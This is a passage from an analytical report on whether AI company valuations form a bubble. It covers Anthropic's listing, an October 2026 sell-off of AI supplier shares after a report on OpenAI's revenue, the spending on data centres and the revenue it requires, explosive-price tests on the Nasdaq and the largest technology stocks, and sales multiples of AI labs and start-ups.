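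According to Zinner, Google can postpone some of its funding if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets. Anthropic has beaten these targets so far, but if it missed them, the money could become unavailable just when it was needed.

The investments also connect the labs' valuations to the cloud companies' profits. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a passage from its accounts quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its income from the investment that quarter exceeded its income from advertising. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives Amazon's and Google's expected stakes after the listing, which were worth about $220 billion and $205 billion at the listing price. If Anthropic's valuation halved, the two companies would together lose more than $210 billion on paper.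 They would lose no cash, but their reported profits would fall, probably while their sales of computing to AI companies were also weakening.

### The sell-off of 8 October 2026

On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its run-rate revenue was approaching $50 billion. Earlier press reports had put it at $68 billion, which included the share kept by partners such as Microsoft. Share prices were already falling that morning and fell faster after the report. Most of the figures below come from *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026), and those for Nebius and the two makers of optical parts come from 鲍.

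| Company or index | Business | Fall that day |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Optoelectronics | Optical parts for data centres | 13% |
| Coherent | Optical parts | 9.6% |
| CoreWeave | Computing rental | 8% |
| Nebius | Computing rental | over 7% |
| Oracle | Software and cloud computing | 5.5% |
| Intel | Chips | 5.3% |
| Super Micro | Servers | almost 5% |
| Broadcom, AMD | Chips | 4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 2.9% |
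| Nasdaq | Technology-heavy share index | 1.25% |
| S&P 500 | Large American companies | 0.5% |

Most of the difference came from how OpenAI counted its sales, and customers had not spent less than people thought. The same presentation showed strong growth, which Wheatley reports as a 77% rise in the run rate during the third quarter and 鲍 reports as a 77% rise in revenue over a year.

Investors could still have had a good reason to sell, because the lower figure is a better measure of what OpenAI can afford to pay Oracle and CoreWeave. The higher figure is a better measure of demand for OpenAI's models, which also matters to suppliers with long contracts.

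The order of the falls looks reasonable. Computing-rental companies, which depend heavily on a few AI customers, fell further than Oracle, which has a large older software business. Makers of optical parts fell most, perhaps because their sales depend on how fast their customers expand. But some shares routinely swing more than others. If CoreWeave's shares normally move 2.5 times as much as the Nasdaq, a 1.25% fall in the index would explain a fall of about 3%, leaving only the other 5 percentage points to explain.

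The day's trading is evidence that investors see these companies as dependent on OpenAI's revenue. It can't show that their shares were overpriced before or correctly priced afterwards. It also can't be used to compare leaders with followers, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a share price that day.

### When a lab's shares fall, and when it succeeds

Anthropic's shares began trading six weeks later, on 19 November. They rose 17% that day and soon afterwards fell 12% in a day, while the Nasdaq fell 3.7%, according to Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*. The index fell much more than it had on 8 October, and the leader fell along with the rest of the market.

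Landymore blames the fall in Anthropic's shares on insiders who sold after the first day's rise, and thinks the fall spread to other technology companies. But technology shares had been falling for weeks, so the rest of the market may have pulled Anthropic down instead. Insider sales are also weak evidence about demand for AI, so they would be a poor reason for other companies to lose value.

Good news for a lab can hurt other companies too. On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released a legal add-on for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal information and software, fell by more than 10%. Investors apparently feared that lawyers would buy from Anthropic instead. The same reasoning would apply to Harvey and Legora, young AI start-ups that sell to the same lawyers, but both are private, so nobody could see how the launch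 affected their value.

Valuation theory distinguishes news about how much money AI will earn from news about who will earn it, and these events fit that distinction. The report about OpenAI raised doubts about the total, and shares fell across the supply chain. The legal add-on was a sign that more of the money might go to the labs, and the companies that lost value were the ones it would compete with. Successful labs are therefore good customers for CoreWeave but potentially dangerous competitors for Harvey, so the valuations of other AI companies may not move together.

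### Are the data centres the bubble?

Some estimates put spending on AI infrastructure at up to $800 billion a year, Landymore reports, more than ten times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales. The large cloud companies are paying for much of this infrastructure. If the spending is a mistake, it matters far more than overpriced application companies, because all 40 of those on the AI 100 list are worth $629 billion together.

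The cloud companies pay for data centres mostly with cash from other businesses, such as online advertising. Free cash flow, the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending, shows whether that is enough. A company whose operations bring in $150 billion and that spends $200 billion on data centres has a free cash flow of minus $50 billion, and must cover the shortfall by borrowing, using savings or raising money from shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that even Google, one of the richest companies in the world, planned to raise $80 billion of outside money for its AI expansion. In October Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after search advertising, its main source of cash, grew more slowly than investors expected.

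Capital spending also leaves out some payments the companies have committed to. Amazon has signed $165 billion of leases that have not started, according to Sean. These leases don't count as debt on its balance sheet or reduce its free cash flow until they start.

#### How much revenue the spending requires

According to Bernstein and Cummings, several analysts working separately estimated that the companies will need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of added AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify their spending. Callum Williams, a journalist at The Economist, collected the estimates.

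All such estimates work backwards from spending to revenue, much as one can work backwards from a share price. The answer depends on the return that investors want, how quickly the equipment wears out, taxes, and how revenue grows over time. An example with invented assumptions shows how the calculation works:

1. Cloud companies spend $800 billion in one year on data centres and chips that last six years, and they want a return of 10% a year. They need $184 billion a year for six years, after other costs.
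2. Electricity, staff, taxes and similar costs take 40% of revenue. The companies therefore need revenue of $306 billion a year.
3. They spend the same amount each year from 2026 to 2029. In 2030 all four years' equipment is in use, so they need about $1.2 trillion.

This is half the lower end of the published range. The required revenue will rise if spending keeps rising. If the equipment lasted only four years, one year's spending would require $421 billion of revenue a year, rather than $306 billion.

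Bernstein and Cummings say the required $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion is five to six times the companies' current AI revenue, on the most generous definition. That implies revenue is about $500 billion today and must grow 50% to 57% a year until 2030. The $500 billion is far above Menlo Ventures' estimate that businesses will spend $177 billion on AI in 2026. Consumer spending and better-targeted advertising may explain part of the difference. But if some of it comes from counting the same dollar several times, actual revenue is lower and has to grow faster. Starting from Menlo's figure, it would have to roughly double every year.

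Both economists think AI has value, and Cummings expects it to produce trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but not as soon as the spending requires. The economists also point out that cheaper open models could hurt the cloud companies both by reducing the labs' need for computing and by lowering the value of the cloud companies' stakes in the labs.

#### The reply from growth and Nvidia's profits

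One reply is that AI revenue is growing faster than required. The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's growth then slowed, but its pace between July and October still amounts to about 130% a year.

This is a reasonable answer for 2026, but the growth has to last for four years. The labs are also too small to fill the data centres alone. Scaling up PitchBook's estimate suggests that Anthropic needs 2030 revenue of roughly $540 billion to $700 billion to justify its listing price. If it reached $600 billion and still spent 58% of that on computing, its suppliers would receive about $350 billion, at most 15% of what the analysts say the spending requires. The cloud companies could therefore have built too much even if Anthropic's shareholders are right about the company.

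Nvidia's results are the other common reply. Its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, twice that of a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Nvidia is already earning these profits, whereas many dot-com shares were supported by hopes of future ones. It keeps 56 cents of each dollar of revenue after all costs, so it could cut its prices a long way before it lost money.

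But about 93% of that revenue came from data centres, so it mostly measures the spending that Bernstein and Cummings are worried about. It shows that cloud companies and others are eager to buy chips, but not whether those buyers' customers will pay enough to justify the purchases. Cisco was also highly profitable in 2000, shortly before its sales collapsed.

#### Who would fail first

Wu thinks the large technology companies could make less money from cloud computing than they hope but would avoid financial distress, because they have plenty of customers who don't depend on AI. He considers the labs and the companies that rent out computing power the most exposed. He made this argument before Anthropic's first profitable quarter, when he also said that companies that train or run AI models had no way to become viable in the short term. That now looks too pessimistic for Anthropic, but it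 still describes OpenAI. He may have been too optimistic about the large technology companies, given how much they have since promised to spend.

If he is broadly right, the companies that lose the most money could be different from those most likely to fail. A cloud company that overspends by $100 billion might survive with lower profits for years, as the established British railways did after 1845. CoreWeave, with borrowed money and fewer customers, might not survive a much smaller loss.

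## What statistical tests for bubbles find in AI shares

Some economists look for bubbles in how share prices move, without first estimating what a company is worth. Their best-known test, by Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, checks whether a price grows faster the higher it gets. Other economists study past surges in share prices to see which ended in a crash. Both methods need years of regular prices, so they are more useful for studying chipmakers and large technology companies than start-ups.

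### How the explosive-price test works

The test uses one regression, which *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives in this form:

Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + ψ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + ψₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

Here y is usually the logarithm of the price, so Δyₜ, its change in month t, is roughly that month's percentage growth. Growth this month equals a constant, α, plus β times last month's y, plus the effect of growth in recent months, plus a random shock, ε.

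If β is zero, the price level has no effect on growth, and the price follows a random walk. If β is negative, a high price tends to fall back. If β is positive, a higher price leads to faster growth, and economists call the price explosive. Suppose α is 0.02, β is 0.5, y starts at zero, and there are no shocks or lingering effects. The share then rises by about 2% in the first month, 3% in the second and 4.5% in the third. Real values of β are far smaller, but growth speeds up in the same way. A share that rises by a steady 2% every month has a β of zero, however high its price goes.

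A single regression over the whole period can miss a bubble, because a boom and the crash after it look together like a price that returns to normal. The researchers therefore repeat the regression many times:

1. They set a minimum window. For 611 months of data, their rule gives 50 months.
2. They run the regression on every stretch of at least that length, which for 611 months means about 158,000 regressions.
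3. In each one, they divide the estimate of β by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. They keep the largest result.
4. They do the same with simulated random walks, which contain no bubble. The real result is significant at the 5% level if only 5% of the random walks produce a larger one.
5. To date an episode, they take the largest result among the windows that end in each month. The episode starts when this figure rises above a threshold and ends when it falls back below.

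*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq Composite index from 1975 to 2025. The result was 2.199, which is significant at the 10% level (threshold 1.996) but not at the usual 5% level (threshold 2.239), even though the data include the dot-com bubble. The test identified only one explosive episode, from November 1999 to March 2000, the last months before the crash, and none between 2020 and 2025.

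### Three studies with different results

Other researchers disagree about the AI years. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), two of whom helped to invent the same test, applied it to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla). They found bubbles in the index and in every company except Apple between December 2022 and January 2025. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again reports clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

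Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, think that such tests raise too many false alarms because they assume constant volatility. When a share becomes more volatile, a few large rises close together can look like explosive growth, even though they are ordinary at that level of volatility. Sarkar and Wells set new thresholds by simulating prices with changing volatility. They used separate thresholds for the start and end of an episode because prices behave differently just after a boom.

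They applied the method to daily prices of the Magnificent Seven and five other companies: the chipmakers TSMC, Broadcom and Micron, the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. The table compares results for the index and the Magnificent Seven. The middle column covers longer samples, so some of its signals may predate the AI boom.

| | Standard test, with market and industry controls (Dec 2022 to Jan 2025) | Standard test, longer samples | Volatility-corrected test |
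|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq index | explosive | only in 1999–2000 | none in 2020–2026 |
| Alphabet | explosive | explosive | from October 2025, still under way |
| Nvidia | explosive | explosive | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| Tesla | explosive | explosive | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Microsoft | explosive | explosive | none |
| Amazon | explosive | none | none |
| Meta | explosive | none | brief |
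| Apple | none | none | none |

All three columns show a signal for Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla, but not always for the same years. Alphabet's episode in the last column begins nine months after the data in the first column end. Sarkar and Wells also give different dates for Nvidia's episode elsewhere in their paper, January to August 2024.

Among the other five companies, they find episodes that began at TSMC in September 2025 and at Micron in October 2025, and both were still under way when their data ended in 2026. Palantir, Broadcom and ASML had shorter episodes. A separate test of the whole period from 2022 to 2026 found explosive behaviour in the shares of six of the twelve companies: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir. An older test that ignores changes in volatility found it in eleven.

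Six is still more than chance would usually produce, since tests at the 10% significance level should give about one false positive among twelve companies. But the shares tend to rise together, so a false positive at one chipmaker makes another more likely. Only Micron's estimate was clearly in the explosive range after allowing for the margin of error.

The lengths of the episodes are hard to interpret. With 1,000 days of data, an episode starts when the test statistic rises above about 0.7 and ends when it is below about 3.5, so an episode at a company whose statistic stays at 2 would end almost as soon as it started. The method also allows only one episode per company, so it could not detect a second one at Nvidia.

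An episode can also end without a crash. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, two months after its episode supposedly ended, compared with about $18 in January 2023. The test had detected that price growth stopped accelerating. If a bubble requires a large fall, Nvidia had not had a bubble. The test can also miss an overpriced share, because a price that stays at twice the share's worth for years will not look explosive.

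### When profits are explosive too

Suppose a company's profit grows by 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% in successive years, and investors always pay 25 times profit. The share price then grows at the same rates. The test will tend to report a bubble, even though the price has stayed at 25 times profit.

Chen and colleagues measured how serious this problem is by simulating markets in which a new technology raises dividend growth for some years and then fades, and investors price shares correctly. The test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of cases, but it did so in 93% when they used share prices with the long-run trend removed, and in 100% when they used the ratio of prices to dividends.

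To correct for this, they remove the part of the price that technology can explain. They estimate how the Nasdaq moved with productivity, investment in information technology and patents during a calmer period before each boom (1975 to 1994 for dot-com, 2006 to 2019 for AI). They then predict the index from these three measures and test the difference between its actual and predicted values.

The test statistic for the dot-com years was 1.952, just above the 10% threshold of 1.918, and the test found an explosive period from December 1999 to March 2000. The statistic for the AI years was −0.275, far below the threshold of 1.810. Between 2020 and 2025, the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the level predicted from the technology measures.

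This result is less reassuring than it looks because the prediction depends heavily on investment. In the AI-era estimate, a 10% rise in information-technology investment raises the predicted index by about 23%. If cloud companies build too many data centres, the excess also raises the predicted index, making higher share prices look justified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can inflate their technology measures, so they don't claim to have ruled out a bubble. They also repeated the test without investment and still found no explosive behaviour.

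A more basic problem is that the ordinary test also found no explosive behavior in the index for those years, so the adjustment had no signal to remove. The dot-com result also disappears if the calm period ends in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1994. Since such a small change can make the method miss the dot-com bubble, it gives only weak evidence that there is no AI bubble.

The adjustment is more informative for individual companies, for which the researchers used revenue and research spending per share. Nvidia had the strongest signal of the seven before the adjustment and none after it, so its explosive share price seems to have followed explosive sales. Microsoft's and Alphabet's signals also disappeared. Tesla's remained, and Apple showed one only after the adjustment, although the model explained Apple's past share price poorly.

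#### Are the profits themselves too high?

Joachim Klement and Francisca Reis, strategists at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, argue that current profits are a poor guide to what shares are worth. *Portents Of Doom* (2026) quotes their calculation, which uses the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE). This ratio is the price of the S&P 500 divided by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years.

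| | CAPE | CAPE, standard deviations above trend | Earnings, standard deviations above trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 32.6 | 1.8 | less than 1 |
| 2000 | 44.2 | 3.3 | less than 1 |
| 2026 | 41.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Investors paid high prices in all three booms, but earnings were fairly normal in the two earlier ones and unusually high in 2026. If earnings returned to trend and share prices did not change, the ratio would be 67.6, which implies that earnings were about 65% above trend.

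Adjusting Nvidia's share price for sales assumes that its revenue is sustainable. But *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* points out that customers may order twice as many chips as they need during a shortage and stop ordering once supply recovers. A share price that rose in line with such orders would still be too high, which weakens the defence of Nvidia's price.

Some of the high earnings also come from the labs' own valuations. According to an article by Baolian Wang quoted in *Portents Of Doom*, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, which raised the S&P 500's earnings for that quarter by about 12%. Much of this was paper gains on investments. The post therefore raises the corrected ratio by another 12%, to 75.7. This is a mistake, because Klement and Reis had already brought earnings down to trend, and one quarter out of forty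 barely changes a ten-year average.

Their argument assumes that earnings will return to the past trend. If AI permanently raises companies' profits, earnings need not do so, and 67.6 is far too pessimistic. The figures also cover 500 large companies, many of which have little to do with AI, so they can't identify a bubble within the AI industry.

### Does the risk differ between layers?

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* argues that it does but doesn't test this view. The paper reports no new estimates and takes its figures from other sources, such as a Goldman Sachs forecast that annual AI capital spending will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. For each layer of the industry, it lists what could support or undermine prices. Chipmakers, for example, have high profits that depend on scarcity, while application makers have customers who can easily switch.

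To find out, the paper proposes estimating what companies in each layer are worth and subtracting the logarithm of that value from the logarithm of the price. A price of twice the estimated value gives 0.69. Researchers would run the explosive-price test on this difference and add measures of media excitement, share issues and whether capital spending pays for itself. The paper predicts stronger signs of a bubble in private valuations, application software and speculative data centres than in profitable suppliers such as Nvidia.

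The other studies partly address the second half of that prediction. Explosive prices were common among chipmakers, which seems to contradict it. But Nvidia's share price no longer looked explosive after it was adjusted for sales, which fits the prediction. Nobody has made the same adjustment for TSMC or Micron, whose episodes are more recent.

The first half, which matters more for a bubble among followers, remains almost untested. Palantir is the only application company in any of these samples, and its value of about $360 billion in March 2026 makes it atypical. None of the studies separately tests a computing-rental company such as CoreWeave. Most other followers are private, and a start-up that raises money twice a year has only ten prices in five years. Each of those prices is a headline valuation that may overstate what the company is worth.

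The frontier labs are also hard to test, because Anthropic had traded for only eleven days by 4 December 2026 and OpenAI has no share price. Some companies in the samples, such as Alphabet and Meta, build their own advanced general models, but their share prices also depend on other large businesses, such as advertising.

### What followed earlier surges

Greenwood, Shleifer and You looked for American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such surges between 1928 and 2012. In 21 of them, the industry's shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years, which they count as a crash. Abroad, 53 of 107 similar surges were followed by a crash.

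The risk rose with the size of the surge. Each row of the table gives the minimum rise, both in total and relative to the market.

| Rise in two years | American surges | Crashed | Foreign surges | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

For comparison, the chance of a crash in any two-year period was 14% for American industries and 24% for foreign ones. The 40 American surges are not all independent cases, since four of them were parts of the dot-com boom.

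Acting on a warning could be costly, even when a crash followed. Software shares met the test in March 1999. They rose another 59% over the next eleven months, then crashed, and two years after the warning they were 36% lower. Health-care shares met the test in April 1978, rose 70% in two years, then met it again and more than doubled.

#### The warning from younger companies

In the American price surges that ended in a crash, 34% of companies had gone public or issued a substantial number of new shares in the past year, compared with 22% in the surges that didn't. The surges that crashed also had larger increases in volatility, and more of their price rise came in the second year. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups, because sales were growing fast in nearly all the surges. Strong revenue at the leading AI companies is therefore little evidence against a coming crash.

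Their measure of share issues uses the number of companies issuing shares rather than the dollar value of the issues, so SpaceX's listing, which makes Lamont's total for the whole market hard to interpret, would count as one company among many.

The feature most relevant to followers is what the researchers call age tilt, which measures whether younger companies led the rise. They calculate an industry's average return twice, first counting every company equally and then giving older companies more weight, and subtract the second figure from the first. Suppose a company listed for 20 years gains 50% and one listed for two years gains 150%. The equal average is 100% and the average weighted by years listed is 59%, so the age tilt is 41 percentage points.

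The average tilt was 5 points in the American surges that crashed and −2 points in those that did not. The American industries that crashed had older companies on average, so the warning sign was newer companies' shares rising faster than those of established ones, not a young industry. This is close to a test of the price gap, because followers' shares should rise faster than leaders' if investors become more excited about followers.

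The evidence that age tilt predicts crashes is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers tested eleven features, and some would have appeared to predict crashes by luck. After a strict correction for this, age tilt is not statistically significant in the American data. But it also preceded crashes abroad, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

A high age tilt preceded a crash of the whole industry, not just of its younger companies. The researchers measured the fall with companies weighted by market value. If followers make up 10% of an industry's value, losing all of them would lower the industry's value by only 10%. The American crashes averaged 60%, so the large companies must usually have fallen too. Past surges led by young companies therefore give little support to the idea that followers will collapse while the leaders hold their value.

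No study has calculated the age tilt for AI shares, and the closest published figure is for chipmakers. State Street's *Mind on the Market* (2026) reports that from the start of the year to 10 July 2026, the Magnificent Seven lagged an index of chip shares by nearly 80% and the S&P 500 by more than 7%. Chip shares therefore beat the wider market by roughly 70 percentage points in about six months, most of the way to the threshold of 100 points in two years. That is a warning about chipmakers, but newcomers didn't lead the rise, since Nvidia, Micron and TSMC have been listed for decades.

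Among private companies, at least one comparison is evidence against a rise led by followers. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its listing, while Sierra's rose 60% in roughly the same period, though Sierra was one of the most expensive application makers relative to sales.

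## Which figures would show where an AI bubble lies

Start-ups have too few prices for statistical tests, so anyone looking for a bubble among them has to compare ratios, such as the eight in the table. V is a company's valuation, S is its annual or run-rate revenue and g is its expected growth over the next year. As in the earlier formula for required revenue, r is the yearly return investors want, T is the number of years, m is the net margin and P is the final price-earnings ratio.

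| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sales multiple | V / S | A valuation and a revenue figure from about the same date |
| Multiple adjusted for growth | (V / S) / (1 + g) | The same, plus a growth forecast |
| Required revenue / current revenue | V(1 + r)^T / (m × P × S) | The same, plus assumptions about return, margin and final price |
| Share of value / share of revenue | (group's V / total V) / (group's S / total S) | Valuations and revenue for every company on one list |
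| Gross margin after computing | (S − direct costs) / S | Computing costs, split between serving customers and training |
| Customer retention | Last year's customers' spending now / their spending then | Revenue by customer |
| Revenue from other AI companies | Sales to AI companies / S | Customer lists and the customers' own accounts |
| Change in price at a later sale | New share price / old share price − 1 | Prices per share from rounds, resales, takeovers and listings |

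### Sales multiples in late 2026

Even for Anthropic, both the market value and the sales used to calculate the sales multiple are uncertain. Its shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but $1.3 trillion according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). At that share price, the two valuations imply about 18.0 billion and 13.4 billion shares. The larger number probably includes staff options and other rights to future shares. Start-ups' headline valuations usually include these too, so $1.75 trillion is the fairer figure for a comparison.

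OpenAI's December target of $1.25 trillion was down from $1.43 trillion in October. That month, PitchBook's *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling* (2026) estimated the company's value at closer to $1 trillion.

The table uses run rates of $80 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI. The last column uses third-quarter revenue times four, which is $67.8 billion for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI.

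| | Valuation | Multiple of run rate | Multiple of Q3 revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first-day close | $1.75tn | 22 | 26 |
| Anthropic, fewer shares counted | $1.3tn | 16 | 19 |
| OpenAI, price sought in December | $1.25tn | 25 | 31 |
| OpenAI, last widely listed valuation | $852bn | 17 | 21 |
| AI 100, average | – | 57 | – |

The AI 100 average uses run-rate revenue, so it can be compared with the two labs' multiples of 22 and 25. Investors pay more than twice as much per dollar of revenue for the average company on that list as for either lab.

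Whether Anthropic or OpenAI is cheaper relative to revenue depends on the accounting. Anthropic is valued at 22 times its revenue run rate and OpenAI at 25 times, but Anthropic counts the cloud companies' share of its sales as revenue and OpenAI does not. If OpenAI counted the cloud companies' share of its own sales, its run rate would be $68 billion and its multiple would be 18. If Anthropic instead left that share out, its multiple would be about 24, assuming cloud companies keep 16% of the 48% of its sales that pass through them.

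PitchBook lists the multiple of Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue, as infinity. An average has to leave such companies out.

### What growth does to the ranking

The next table again divides each valuation by next year's sales, but under two assumptions about growth. The middle column assumes that each group's growth over the past year repeats, using the median for the AI 100. The last column assumes that Anthropic grows at its pace between July and October, OpenAI's revenue stays flat as it did in the autumn, and the AI 100's median growth halves. Buchanan's method would not work here because it gives no result for a company whose sales are flat.

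| | Multiple of run rate | Next year's sales, past growth repeats | Next year's sales, growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2 (growth of 1,100%) | 10 (130%) |
| OpenAI | 25 | 8 (210%) | 25 (0%) |
| AI 100 | 57 | 15 (275%) | 24 (138%) |

Anthropic is the cheapest in every column. The AI 100 is the most expensive in the first two, but OpenAI costs about as much in the last. OpenAI's 25 there is probably too high, because a couple of flat months are weak evidence for a whole year without growth.

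The prices can also be compared without choosing one growth rate. The AI 100's multiple is 2.6 times Anthropic's. For the two to be equally good value, assuming similar profit margins, an AI 100 company's sales must eventually grow 2.6 times as much as Anthropic's. If it grows 275% a year and Anthropic 130%, this takes about two years. If it grows 138% a year instead, it takes about 30 years. The case for these start-ups therefore depends on how long they can grow faster than Anthropic.

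Correcting for the special rights attached to start-up shares, at the 48% that Gornall and Strebulaev found, lowers the required factor to 1.8.

Differences in growth don't seem to explain prices among the start-ups either. Tunguz compared Harvey, Legora and Sierra at about $100 million of run-rate revenue each. Their valuations ranged from 50 to 100 times revenue, and the fastest-growing company was near the bottom of that range. An older comparison by Palazzolo, *OpenAI Is a (Relative) Steal*, found that eight AI start-ups raised money at an average of 83 times the next twelve months' projected sales. OpenAI had one of the lowest multiples, even though using projected sales already allows for expected growth.

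### How much revenue the prices require

To return investors 15% a year for seven years, a company with a net margin of 20% and a final price-earnings ratio of 25 would need annual revenue of 0.53 times its starting valuation by the end of that period. On these assumptions, Anthropic would need about $930 billion a year by 2033 and OpenAI about $665 billion.

| | Required / current revenue | Growth needed per year |
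|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 42% |
| OpenAI | 13 | 45% |
| OpenAI, if new investors end up with 30% | 19 | 52% |
| AI 100 average | 30 | 63% |
| AI 100 average, if the net margin is 10% | 61 | 80% |

If every company gets the same assumptions, this measure multiplies every sales multiple by 0.53 and leaves the ranking unchanged. It is useful when there is a reason to use different assumptions for different companies. A row that assumes new investors fits OpenAI, because it loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. The row with the lower margin is probably right for an application maker that pays most of its revenue to a lab.

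The result also depends heavily on how the company is valued at the end of the forecast. PitchBook's estimate for Anthropic uses a required return of 12% and assumes growth drops to 3% a year after 2030, which values the company at about 11 times its yearly free cash flow by then. Scaled up to $1.75 trillion, PitchBook's method requires revenue of roughly $630 billion to $820 billion in 2030, or growth of 67% to 79% a year. The formula above requires only 42% because it assumes investors will still pay 25 times profit in 2033, which makes sense only if they expect more growth after that.

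In June, PitchBook valued Anthropic at $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion in its most optimistic case. The first-day price was above that range. But Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion when PitchBook made the estimate and $80 billion by October, so a new estimate would probably be higher.

Adding up the required revenues tests for a big market delusion across the whole sector. The other 98 companies on the AI 100 would need about $950 billion a year in revenue, at 0.53 times their valuations, and the two labs would bring the total to around $2.5 trillion. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative-AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. The comparison is too pessimistic, because some of the $2.5 trillion would be counted twice when application makers pay labs, and companies such as Stripe earn much of their revenue outside AI. Even if only half of the total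 had to come from AI customers, AI spending would have to grow about sixfold in seven years.

### Shares of value and shares of revenue

If AI companies other than the frontier labs have 20% of the industry's value and 10% of its revenue, investors pay twice as much per dollar of revenue for them as for the industry as a whole. Comparing these two shares is the most direct test of a price gap between groups, but it works only if both shares come from the same list of companies.

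Comparing valuations from one list of companies with revenues from another can give a misleading result. Anthropic and OpenAI have about half of the AI 100's value, and they earned 89% of the revenue in The Decoder's count of 34 start-ups. Combining those shares makes the other companies look about eight times as expensive as the two labs, relative to revenue. But the AI 100 includes Stripe, Databricks, Waymo, Anduril and Ramp, which Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer value at $625 billion in total. If the revenue list leaves these companies out, the calculation includes their value but not their revenue.

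A different combination of figures gives the opposite result. Exponential View, Azeem Azhar's research firm, modelled the revenue of more than 1,000 companies and removed double counting by subtracting what each company pays the next. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* reports that model developers had 11% of the remaining revenue in early 2026 and application companies 7%. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* puts first-quarter revenue at about $5 billion for developers and $2.5 billion for application companies. Application companies thus earned 33% to 39% of the two groups' combined revenue, depending on the source, but have only 24% of their combined value on the AI 100. That makes them look cheaper than the developers relative to revenue.

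Neither result is reliable. The Decoder counts the money an application maker passes on to a lab as part of the application maker's revenue, but Exponential View doesn't. Exponential View also includes Google's models, which have no valuation on the AI 100.

Old valuations distort the shares too. Updating the AI 100's valuations to $1.75 trillion for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI raises the two labs' share of the list's value from 50% to 63%. The definition of AI revenue matters even more. Dubach found four widely cited figures for 2025 that ranged from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. A group with $10 billion in revenue would have 27% of the lowest total and less than 1% of the highest.

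#### A small test on one list

Exponential View's published figures cover revenue but not valuations. The Information compares the multiples of selected start-ups, without enough data to calculate total revenue and total valuations. S&P Global (2026) weights a group of listed companies by market value and by AI revenue, but uses the weights to track share returns.

PitchBook's June table gives a valuation and a run rate for each company, but it covers only five: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Databricks and Safe Superintelligence. Together they were worth $2.23 trillion and had revenue of about $86 billion, if OpenAI's was $30 billion.

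| How the test treats xAI | Others' share of value | Others' share of revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one of the other companies | 18.6% | 10.0% | 1.9 |
| As a frontier lab | 7.4% | 6.3% | 1.2 |
| Left out | 8.4% | 6.6% | 1.3 |

Most of the apparent price gap comes from xAI, which PitchBook valued at $250 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. That valuation is only the part of SpaceX's price that the merger assigned to xAI, and xAI is itself a frontier lab. Without xAI, the others are slightly more expensive relative to revenue than the group as a whole, because Safe Superintelligence has no revenue. Databricks alone accounts for almost exactly the same share of the group's value as of its revenue.

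A proper test also requires the combined revenue of the other 98 companies in the AI 100. Anthropic and OpenAI are together valued at 23 times their run-rate revenue, on the latest figures. The other companies, worth $1.78 trillion, would need about $77 billion of run-rate revenue to have the same multiple. Bessemer and Newcomer published only valuations and funding, but they used revenue in their ranking, so they could probably make this comparison.

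### Checking the quality of revenue

Gross margin shows whether sales can turn into profit, but it can change with the mix of customers even if each customer is as profitable as before. PitchBook estimates that a lab may earn a margin of 15% to 25% on heavy users who pay by usage and more than 60% on light subscribers. A lab that earns half its revenue from each group, at margins of 20% and 60%, has a gross margin of 40%. If heavy users grow to three-quarters of its revenue, its gross margin drops to 30%.

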